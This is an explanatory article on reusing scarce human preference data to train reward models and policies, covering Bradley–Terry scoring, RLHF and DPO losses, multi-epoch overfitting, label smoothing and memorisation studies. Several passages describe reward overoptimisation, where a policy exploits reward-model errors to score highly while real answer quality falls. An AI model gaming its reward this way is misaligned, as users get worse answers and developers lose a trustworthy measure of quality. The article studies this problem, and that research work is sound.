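# Reusing scarce human preference data without teaching models its quirks

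## What is preference data, and why is it reused?

Preference data are records of people choosing between answers written by a language model. A developer gives the model a prompt, has it write two answers and asks a person, called an annotator, which is better. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's label for the better one make up a comparison. Since about 2022, developers have used collections of tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons to turn systems that only continue text into assistants that follow instructions, decline some requests and write in a tone people like.

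A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it can't determine whether a condolence note is kind, so developers train models on people's choices between responses. People can often judge kindness even when they could not have written the note themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook current to 2026, Lambert takes this gap between judging and writing as the main reason the approach works. But a model trained on choices learns from whatever decided them, which may be something other than the quality the developer had in mind. Comparisons are also expensive, so developers reuse them many times.

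### How one comparison comes about

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic collected an early preference dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each turn, they saw two possible replies, marked the more helpful and honest one on a graded scale, and continued the conversation. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic largely let workers rely on their intuition about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It vetted them by the quality of their writing and did not check their labels.

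It then discarded every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the faintest preference and stored the rest as wins of equal weight, so a moderate preference was recorded the same way as an overwhelming one.

Other collections work differently. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, about 40 screened contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives up to 36 comparisons per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) asked participants to place each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants did not see. Scores can be converted into comparisons, but not the reverse. In all these designs the label is relative, so the preferred answer may be wrong as well as the rejected ones.

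### From labels to scores

A choice between two particular answers becomes useful once a model can extend it to answers nobody has compared. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

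Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score has no meaning on its own.

A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to give any answer such a score. As Lambert describes the standard recipe, the developer takes a language model, adds a small final layer that outputs one number, and adjusts the whole so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which for one comparison is

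loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. It then predicts that annotators will choose the first answer 73% of the time. If the annotator chooses the first answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chooses the other, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The correction to the gap between the scores is also larger in the second case, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer that was not chosen, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, whether the model was wrong or the annotator clicked carelessly.

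If a hundred people had judged this pair and 73 had chosen the first answer, a gap of about 1 would fit best, and more training would not change it. But most comparisons have only one label, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5, and never reaches zero. The model does not become nearly certain about a pair that would divide people only because it must fit other comparisons with the same parameters and because training ends. After brief training, the predictions can be quite well calibrated. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the logistic curve closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

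### From scores to behaviour

The language model whose behaviour the developer wants to change is called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process would drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

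maximise: average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty for that answer is β × log 10, or about 2.3β, so a small gain in score doesn't justify a large shift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it trained on, and because without it the policy could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring replies.

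Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reaches the same objective with no separate reward model. Write π for the policy's probability of an answer and π₀ for the starting model's. The policy that exactly maximises the objective above has a known form:

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

That is, take the starting model's probability and scale it up according to the score; Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add to one. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

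loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

The policy therefore serves as its own reward model, and an answer's score is how much more likely training has made it. The choice between RLHF and DPO matters when data is reused, because they train the policy on different answers. RLHF trains it on answers it has just generated, and the old comparisons affect it only through the reward model. DPO trains it directly on the recorded answers, whichever model wrote them.

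### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Developers set some comparisons aside before training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these in which the trained model scores the annotator's preferred answer higher. Random guessing would get 50%, and 100% is not a realistic target because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of annotators who had supplied training data, and 69.6% accurate for annotators who had not.

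An epoch is one pass of training through a dataset. Overfitting means fitting the training comparisons at the expense of new ones, and it usually shows when accuracy keeps rising on the training set but falls on held-out data. According to Lambert, most developers train reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting.

Overoptimisation happens when a developer pushes a policy so far towards a high reward-model score that the true quality of its answers drops. Lambert stresses that this can happen even when the reward model has excellent held-out accuracy, because the policy gets better at earning a score that doesn't quite measure what people want. A typical result is long, confident answers that help nobody. In a well-known demonstration by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Lambert retells in *Lecture 9* of an accompanying course, a large reward model stood in for human judgment and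 labelled the data for smaller ones. Policies trained against the small models earned ever higher scores from them, while the large model's scores rose, levelled off and then fell.

The two failures can make each other worse. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against the first model while also scoring it with the second. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, then diverged because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first half. This check is useful but lenient, because both halves came from the same annotators and interface. A habit common to both would raise both scores without creating a gap between them.

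### What a label can carry

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply offers comfort through faith, and another offers it in secular terms. Several things might decide which one an annotator picks. The chosen reply may be warmer and more to the point, which is the preference the developer wants to teach. The annotator may have misread a reply or clicked the wrong button, which is label noise, a label that differs from what the same person would choose on careful reflection. A religious annotator and a secular one may still disagree after careful reflection because their tastes differ. Or both may prefer whichever reply is longer or more neatly formatted, a habit the developer would rather the model did not learn.

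A quirk is a regularity in the labels that developers do not want models to learn, and that comes from particular annotators, the sampling of answers or the method of collection. For instance, Bai's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, presumably because a link looks like evidence and few people click on it.

Collecting more labels solves only some of the problems with preference data. Random mistakes average out as more people judge the same pair. Differences of taste settle into a stable split, say 60 to 40, that more labels won't remove. If annotators share a quirk, more labels strengthen the evidence for it, and it can't be distinguished from a real preference using the dataset alone.

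Preference data can pick up quirks before annotation begins, because annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to each everyday prompt from each of 21 language models in the ordinary way and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer leaning towards traditional values. Explicitly asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. In most of the ordinary sets, an annotator who wanted a traditional answer would have had to choose something else, so the label would not have recorded that preference.

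The use of preference data assumes that what people want can be reduced to a single number. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace this idea back through Bentham to the seventeenth century. They also point out that the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward, while human preferences drift. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that if preferences change with time and context, a label collected once and trained on repeatedly may describe a choice the annotator would no longer make.

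### Why human comparisons are scarce

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and above ten dollars for some prompts. A label from a language model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs roughly $500,000 and might deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data unusable. Vendors have a limited supply of capable people and favour large or famous customers. Developers must book mathematics and programming work weeks ahead because it requires expert annotators.

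Ordinary people's opinions are much cheaper. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or under £16,000 in wages for 1,500 participants and more than 68,000 scored answers. Careful judgments are scarce when they must come from people who know the subject and cover answers written by the model now in training. Developers call comparisons between that model's own answers on-policy data. Lambert regards this data as particularly important for effective RLHF, but it becomes outdated as the model changes.

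Companies release little of the preference data they buy. Contracts often forbid it, and frontier laboratories treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. According to Lambert, no open model in 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Researchers therefore keep reusing a few public collections. These include the Anthropic data, known as HH-RLHF; PRISM; Community Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues; votes from LMArena (now called Arena), a website where visitors compare two models' answers; NVIDIA's HelpSteer series; MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI; and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model.

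| Dataset | Size | Source of the answers | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 comparisons | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | US crowdworkers; about 20 people supplied some 80% of the early data |
| PRISM | 68,371 scored answers in 8,011 conversations | 21 models | 1,500 people born in 75 countries |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | Model answers deliberately varied in the values they express | People in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
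| LMArena | 33,000 comparisons in the first release, more in later ones | Pairs of competing models | Visitors to the site |
| HelpSteer | About 40,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference | Various language models | Paid annotators |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 comparisons | Open and commercial models | Crowdworkers and experts, four per comparison |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts with four answers each | A pool of language models | GPT-4 |

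### Forms of reuse

The simplest way to reuse a dataset is to train on it for more epochs. Training a later model on it is more common and easier to overlook. Rafailov and colleagues planned for this in DPO, which assumes that the starting model wrote the answers. With a public dataset that model may be unavailable, so they first train a substitute on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. The data can be years old. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses ratings that participants gave the PRISM answers in late 2023 for experiments in tailoring models to individual people. The ratings still record what people thought, but about answers from models that have since been superseded.

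Developers can also use a small set of human comparisons to guide a language model that labels a much larger set. The human comparisons can serve as worked examples, as training data or as a check on the model's labels. A few annotators' habits can then spread to comparisons that no person judged.

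## What happens when a model trains on the same comparisons more than once?

A reward model learns most of what it can from a preference dataset on the first pass. On the second pass, it can lower its loss by memorising the answers and labels it has already seen, without getting better at scoring new answers. Most developers therefore stop after one epoch, but several groups have trained for two, three or five epochs with little damage. The results seem to depend mainly on how noisy the labels are, how freely the model can change, and whether the developers measure accuracy or loss.

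### The one-epoch rule

The one-epoch rule is about as old as RLHF for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting a small amount of human data. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) made a similar case for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Five epochs on a dataset are roughly equivalent to one epoch on five shuffled copies of it, which are much less varied than the same amount of fresh text.

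Ouyang and colleagues tested the rule on InstructGPT's reward model. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by up to half made little difference, but training for more than one epoch quickly worsened the held-out loss.

They also found that a model could overfit within a single epoch. A contractor's ranking of nine answers puts each answer in eight comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the model updated on the same answer up to eight times in one pass and overfitted. So they put all the comparisons for a prompt into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. Each answer then contributed to only one update per epoch. This also took less compute, because the model processed each answer once instead of eight times.

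*Command A* (Cohere, 2025), which describes a 111-billion-parameter model for business use, reports that Cohere's reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. The paper gives no figures, so it isn't clear whether accuracy fell or only the loss got worse.

Cohere responded by splitting training into two stages. For the first, it relabelled about 4 million lower-quality comparisons with an ensemble of reward models, then trained on them for one epoch in batches of 1,024, with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. The second stage used about 350,000 high-quality comparisons in batches of 16, with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about thirteen times lower.

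The targets were soft labels, numbers between 0 and 1 that replace a plain win. In the second stage some came from the strength of annotators' preferences and others from ensembles of models. If an ensemble's label contradicted the human one, Cohere moved the comparison to the first stage. Its most trusted comparisons received a label of 0.999, and trusted ties received 0.5. For a soft label y, the loss is

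loss = −y log σ(gap) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(gap))

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. This loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals y. With a label of 1 it keeps falling as the gap widens. With a label of 0.999 it reaches its minimum at a gap of log 999, or about 6.9, and then rises, so even a model that fits the label perfectly has a reason to stop. Cohere changed the labels, the data and the learning rate together, however, so its recipe doesn't reveal which change mattered most.

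### When repetition does little harm

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs without a significant fall in held-out accuracy, although they used one or two epochs for the models in their main experiments. Coste, Anwar and colleagues also trained small reward models for five epochs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used two epochs because the held-out loss was still improving during the second and levelled off in the third.

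Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest sweep for *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark where a reward model must usually pick the one good answer out of four. They trained 120 reward models and compared one, two and three epochs, dropping the third because it brought no strong benefit. They then listed the best model for each of eighteen combinations of starting model and training data. Eight of these had trained for two epochs and ten for one. They conclude that more than one epoch can help, but this split is about what one would expect if the second epoch usually made little difference.

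Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that their reward models did best on held-out data after one epoch. Further training caused a modest but consistent decline. After three epochs, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the model began to see the same comparisons again. If the model had learned only general rules, the loss would have fallen smoothly from one epoch to the next.

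| Study | Reward model | Labels | Effect of further epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6 billion parameters | Human | Held-out loss clearly worse |
| Cohere | Size not given | Human and model | Collapse in the second epoch |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, adapters | Human; 58,000 and 137,000 comparisons | Accuracy 2 to 3 points lower after three |
| *Regularizing Hidden States* | Adapters | Mixed collection; 400,000 comparisons | Loss level after two |
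| Singhal and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Human choices, upvotes and synthetic labels | No significant fall in accuracy over five |
| Coste and colleagues | 44 million parameters | Simulated, without noise | Only minor differences in held-out loss between models after five |
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly 8 billion parameters | Largely from GPT-4o | Two about as good as one |

Some of these results conflict less than they appear to, because accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, while the loss also depends on the gap between them. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and every gap is 1. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training widens every gap to 3 without changing any ranking, accuracy stays at 70%, but the average loss rises to 0.95. A model that gave each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred would have a loss of only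 0.69. Singhal and colleagues could therefore have seen stable accuracy even if held-out loss was rising, as it did for Ouyang and colleagues.

Whether the overconfidence matters depends on how developers use the scores. If they only use them to pick the best of several answers, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. It matters a lot in RLHF, because tripling every score has the same effect on the policy as cutting the KL penalty to a third. The policy then moves further from its starting point on the same evidence. Some developers rescale the scores before training the policy, which corrects uniform inflation but not inflation that affects some answers more than others.

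Adapters also seem to reduce overfitting. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model fixed. *Regularizing Hidden States* used two epochs with adapters but only one when training all the weights, because full training overfits more easily. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models with adapters memorised less than fully trained models. But their own reward models also used adapters and still did best after one epoch, so adapters don't eliminate the problem.

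The learning rate matters because a model trained in small steps may not have finished learning after one epoch. In the sweep by Malik and colleagues, a third epoch sometimes helped, mainly at the lower learning rates. The effect of dataset size is harder to judge because the studies with larger datasets also used different labels and models. For a developer training all of a model's weights on single human labels, one epoch is still the sensible default. A second is worth testing with adapters, a low learning rate or unusually consistent labels.

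### Why a lone label is risky to repeat

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the problem to datasets that cover possible answers unevenly. It simplifies RLHF to one prompt with a handful of possible answers, each with its own score that training can set freely.

Suppose annotators compare answer A with answer C 100 times, and A wins 60. They compare answer B with C only once, and B wins. The evidence for A is moderate but solid, while a single click says very little about B. Training starts with all three scores equal. At that point each win pushes an answer's score up by a fixed amount, and each loss pushes it down by the same amount. After one step on the whole dataset, the change in each score is proportional to wins minus losses:

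A: 60 − 40 = 20  
B: 1 − 0 = 1  
C: 40 − 61 = −21

A is well ahead. But if training continues, A's score settles where the model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, which is a gap of log(60/40), or 0.41. B's score has no such limit, because the model can always lower its loss by becoming more certain that B beats C. B overtakes A once its own gap over C passes 0.41. A policy trained to maximize the score will then choose B based on a single click.

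In this example, overfitting and overoptimisation have the same cause. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a case with three answers in which full training fails badly at least 9% of the time. The best answer has a true score of 1 and the other two have 0, and annotators almost always see the same two answers. The third answer has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and then a 27% chance of winning that comparison despite being worse, so both happen about 10% of the time. More comparisons help only if they include the third answer. With enough comparisons of every pair, ordinary training would recover the true scores.

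This explains why stopping early can work, but counting wins minus losses is a crude way to rank answers. An answer that won all ten of its comparisons would score 10, half of A's score, despite having a much better record. Early stopping guards against lucky answers by limiting the scores of all rarely compared answers, including the good ones.

A real reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, so what it learns from one comparison affects its scores for similar ones. Each epoch also consists of thousands of small steps instead of one. Shared weights can protect B, because thousands of other comparisons limit how the model can score it. This protection weakens as training goes on, because a large model can learn to recognise B itself. Almost every comparison in a typical preference dataset has only one label, as B does.

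### Changing the labels between epochs

Statisticians have a standard remedy for thin evidence, which is to subtract a margin of uncertainty from each score so that rarely compared answers look worse. Zhu and colleagues point out that this margin is hard to compute for a neural network. Their alternative, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training instead:

1. Start with the recorded labels, giving the preferred answer in each comparison a label of 1.
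2. Train the reward model for one epoch.
3. Use the updated model to predict the probability that the preferred answer wins each comparison.
4. Replace each label with a weighted average of its old value and this prediction.
5. Train for another epoch on the new labels, and repeat.

In the language-model experiments, each new label gave the model's prediction a weight of 0.7 and the old label a weight of 0.3. Suppose that after one epoch, the model gives the answer an annotator chose only a 30% chance of winning. The label drops from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. If the prediction is still 30% after the next epoch, the label falls to 0.36, so the target now gives the rejected answer the better chance of winning.

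The method relies on scores and labels changing at different speeds. When a pair has many comparisons, its scores move quickly and reach the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. When a pair has only one, its scores move slowly, and the label drifts towards 0.5 before the gap between the scores grows much. The two speeds must be set carefully. Iterative data smoothing also needs a stopping point, because Zhu and colleagues prove that if the process ran forever, every gap would shrink to zero and every label would become 0.5, erasing even the well-supported preferences. At the end of each epoch, the researchers went back to the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the lowest held-out loss.

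To test the method on text, they took the HH-RLHF comparisons and replaced the human labels with labels sampled from the preference probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the truth. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the held-out loss began to rise after one or two epochs. With smoothing, it fell and then levelled off. Policies trained against the ordinary reward models began to score worse on the 6-billion-parameter model within a few thousand steps, while those trained against the smoothed ones kept improving.

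The simulated labels contained random noise but no quirks, so the experiment shows only that smoothing helps with random errors. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the data may also contribute to the problem. A habit shared by most annotators appears in thousands of comparisons, and smoothing would preserve it for the same reason that it preserves any well-supported preference. Smoothing also weakens the influence of sincere but unusual choices, because the model can't distinguish them from careless clicks.

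### DPO over several epochs

DPO has the same weakness, and in one respect it is worse. The policy is its own reward model, so fitting a label more tightly directly changes the policy's outputs. In RLHF, an extreme score reaches the policy only through a separate training stage with its own KL penalty.

When a comparison has only one label, or its annotators all agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as the score gap between the two answers grows. The best fit gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty that DPO inherits from RLHF then no longer limits the result, and the developer has to rely on the learning rate and the number of steps. For example, suppose β is 0.1, a common value, and training continues until the model assigns 99% probability to a recorded preference. That takes a score gap of 4.6. DPO computes this gap as β times the change in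 log-odds between the two answers, so the log-odds must change by 46, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 10²⁰.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

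loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the target for h is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. Going beyond the target raises the loss, so repeated training on one comparison stops pushing h up once it reaches 5. But every comparison gets the same target, whether the annotator's preference was strong or slight. IPO limits how far a careless label can move the policy, but still treats it as a real preference.

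Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measured what repetition does to policies trained with DPO. They trained adapters on UltraFeedback for several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. After each epoch, they used a language model to compare the policy's answers with those of the starting model. For every model they tested, the policy's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped substantially.

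Their own method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into two or three separate parts and trains a policy on each. The combined system bases each answer's probability on the policy that gives it the lowest probability. A stray label falls into only one part, so it can't make an answer likely unless the other policies also give that answer a high enough probability. With this rule, win rates rose and then levelled off instead of falling. At their best epochs, the PEPO systems beat the starting model 76% of the time for Llama and 87% for Mistral, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two rival methods for preventing overoptimisation.

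PEPO's protection has drawbacks. Each policy learns from only part of the data, and results got worse with too many parts. Generating answers also takes longer, because several policies must score them. And because PEPO requires agreement between policies trained on different parts, it cannot filter out a quirk that appears in every part.

### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping means saving checkpoints during training and keeping the one that does best on some measure. Developers usually use held-out loss because computing it takes almost no effort. Barla and colleagues found that using it leads to the wrong checkpoint for DPO. The loss reached its minimum before the win rate peaked, and higher losses often accompanied better answers. This could happen if the policy was becoming overconfident about the recorded pairs while the answers it generated were still improving.

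Held-out loss isn't a reliable guide for reward models either. Among the models that Coste and colleagues trained for five epochs, small differences in held-out loss did not predict which ones would lead to overoptimisation. The model with the highest loss did not lead to it, but some with lower losses did.

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) trained small T5 models to answer questions, using reward models from different stages of training. Moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones did. Malik and colleagues later found a weaker relationship between accuracy and policy performance in larger models. They trained policies against 17 reward models and got similarly good results from any that scored between about 50 and 68 on their benchmark, as long as the reward model came from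 the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, the policy did much worse, even if the reward model had a high score. An extra epoch that lowers a reward model's accuracy by two points may therefore matter less than reusing the reward model with an unrelated policy.

The alternative is to judge what the policy writes at each checkpoint. That takes more time, and if people do the judging, it uses up the scarce labour that reuse was supposed to save. A language model can judge with less human labour, but in Barla's experiments language models supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so if the two shared a preference, learning it would have counted as an improvement.

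### Why pretraining tolerates more repetition

In pretraining, the one-epoch rule gave way to a more generous one. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text for up to four epochs was almost as good as using fresh text. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, give the formula they fitted to their results. For K epochs on a dataset of size N, the equivalent amount of fresh data is

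N × (1 + 15.39 × (1 − exp(−(K − 1)/15.39)))

Training for four epochs is equivalent to training once on a dataset about 3.7 times as large. Ten epochs are equivalent to one pass over a dataset 7.8 times as large, and no amount of repetition can be equivalent to more than about 16 times the original data.

Yan and colleagues show that the limit is higher for larger datasets. They prove for linear regression, a simplified problem, that the number of useful epochs grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, and they saw the same trend when training language models. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of other text between repeats matters too. In a model with 100 million parameters, the memory of a particular text largely faded after training on another 1 to 5 billion tokens (word fragments). After that, training on the text again lowered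 the loss about as fast as training on new text.

This suggests that preference datasets may be too small. Verhoeven and colleagues discarded any example longer than 1,400 tokens, so their 137,000 comparisons contained at most about 380 million tokens. If forgetting works similarly in reward models, each comparison was repeated long before the model could forget it. But spacing can't be the whole explanation, because a short gap between repeats does not in itself make the second pass harmful. Zuo and colleagues also trained on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with a little web text, making each epoch 0.95 billion tokens, slightly less than the lower end of their range for forgetting. Scores on a mathematics test kept improving for about 125 epochs.

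A comparison also supplies far fewer training targets than the same amount of pretraining text. In pretraining, a model must predict every token, so a page of text supplies hundreds of targets, while a comparison supplies only one, the annotator's choice. The adapters that Verhoeven and colleagues trained had 22.5 million adjustable weights, more than 160 for every comparison in the larger dataset. With that many weights, a model can easily learn to link some detail that identifies a pair to the right label. Pretraining has also given the model most of the abilities it needs, such as recognizing a clear or relevant answer. One pass may be enough to connect those abilities to a score, so a second may add little except the details of particular pairs.

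Noise in the labels makes those details harmful. Because annotators often disagree, a model that fits every label has learned many choices that another annotator would have reversed. The experiments on reward models broadly fit this explanation. Coste and colleagues saw little harm after five epochs with noise-free labels, and Malik and colleagues often did well with two epochs on labels that came largely from a single language model. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately drew noisy labels, overfitting began after one or two epochs. The studies also differ in model size and in how they measured harm, so the comparison is only suggestive. Consistent labels don't make repetition safe for DPO, since Barla's policies got worse after a few epochs on labels from GPT-4.

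## What do models memorise from preference data?

Suppose an annotator compares two recipes for lentil soup and picks the longer one. A model that trains on this comparison could memorise the label and score this recipe higher without getting better at judging other recipes. It could memorise the text and later reproduce part of the recipe. Or it could learn a shortcut, such as "longer answers are better", and apply it to unrelated prompts.

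Experiments have found all three. Reward models memorise labels, especially where a label contradicts a shortcut they have learned. Policies trained directly on comparisons, as in DPO, retain many more traces of the data than policies trained with RLHF. In RLHF the policy sees only the reward model's scores, so most of the recorded text doesn't reach it, but the reward model's shortcuts do.

### Measuring a memorised label

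High accuracy on the training comparisons doesn't prove memorisation, because a model might have predicted the same labels without seeing them. Counterfactual memorisation is how much better a model predicts a label when that comparison was in its training data than when it was not:

memorisation = average P(recorded label), trained with the comparison − average P(recorded label), trained without it

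Suppose models that trained on the soup comparison give its label an average probability of 0.90, and models that never saw it give 0.40. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.50. If the averages were 0.95 and 0.90, the score would be only 0.05, because models could already predict the label from general rules. Averages of 0.30 and 0.25 would also give a score of 0.05, although the models got the label wrong whether or not they had trained on it, so the score has to be read alongside both averages.

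Verhoeven and colleagues measured this for PRISM and for a balanced English-language part of Community Alignment. On each dataset they trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets, so that 20 models trained on any given comparison and five did not. They held out all of a person's comparisons together, because otherwise a model could have learned that person's tastes from one conversation and used them to predict the next. They also arranged the subsets so that no two users shared more than three of their five held-out sets. The models gave most comparisons a high probability whether or not they had trained on them, and strongly memorised comparisons were rare.

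To find out what the memorised comparisons had in common, the researchers described every answer with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They used standard language software and other language models to do this. For each comparison, they calculated the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers. They also included what the datasets record about the user, the strength of the preference and the model that wrote each answer.

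The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation scores from these features. On comparisons left out of its training, it explained 39% of the variation in scores in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. They then used SHAP, a method that divides the difference between each prediction and the average prediction among the features. If the average is 0.1 and the prediction for one comparison is 0.4, SHAP might attribute 0.2 of the difference to the preferred answer being short and 0.1 to its refusing the request.

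The table gives the average size of these contributions, ignoring their direction. "Seen" refers to the probability of the label when the comparison was in the training data, "unseen" to the probability when it was not, and "memorised" to the difference between the two.

| Feature group | PRISM: seen | PRISM: unseen | PRISM: memorised | Community: seen | Community: unseen | Community: memorised |
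|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Details about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

### Memorising the easy comparisons

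Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorised obvious comparisons more than difficult ones. They argue that a good reward model would instead learn general rules for the obvious comparisons and memorise only the difficult ones. The more strongly users preferred one answer, the more training on the comparison raised the probability of its label. For unseen comparisons in PRISM, the strength of the preference made little difference except at the extremes.

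They think this happens because widening the gap between two answers' scores always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss and is safe when one answer is clearly better, so training keeps widening it for pairs the model already ranks correctly. This is plausible, but it means some of what they call memorisation is only growing confidence. For example, a label whose probability rises from 0.70 to 0.98 gets a memorisation score of 0.28 even though the ranking never changed.

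The loss used to train the PRISM models may also have contributed. The researchers added a term that depends on the strength of the preference, a technique from Meta's Llama 2. They quote the Llama 2 developers as saying that the term helps with clearly separable pairs and hurts with similar ones, which is close to the pattern the researchers found.

The Community Alignment models were trained without this term, but for them the strength of a preference had to be estimated from cases where several people judged the same answers. If ten people split evenly over a pair, a model that sees only the text can't give their labels an average probability above 0.50, however long it trains. If nine of them agree, the limit rises to 0.90. A model can therefore memorise less from pairs that divide people.

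It also isn't obvious that a reward model should memorise controversial comparisons. Remembering the right choice might help when two answers differ by a subtle factual error, but not when people disagree because their tastes differ.

### Memorising how the dataset was made

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 models had written each answer. The reward models were not given the models' names, but they could detect differences in style. They learned to favour some models' answers over others, ranking the models much as users did, and then memorised the exceptions. When an answer from a low-ranked model won, the reward models usually predicted the label badly if they had not trained on that comparison, and much better if they had.

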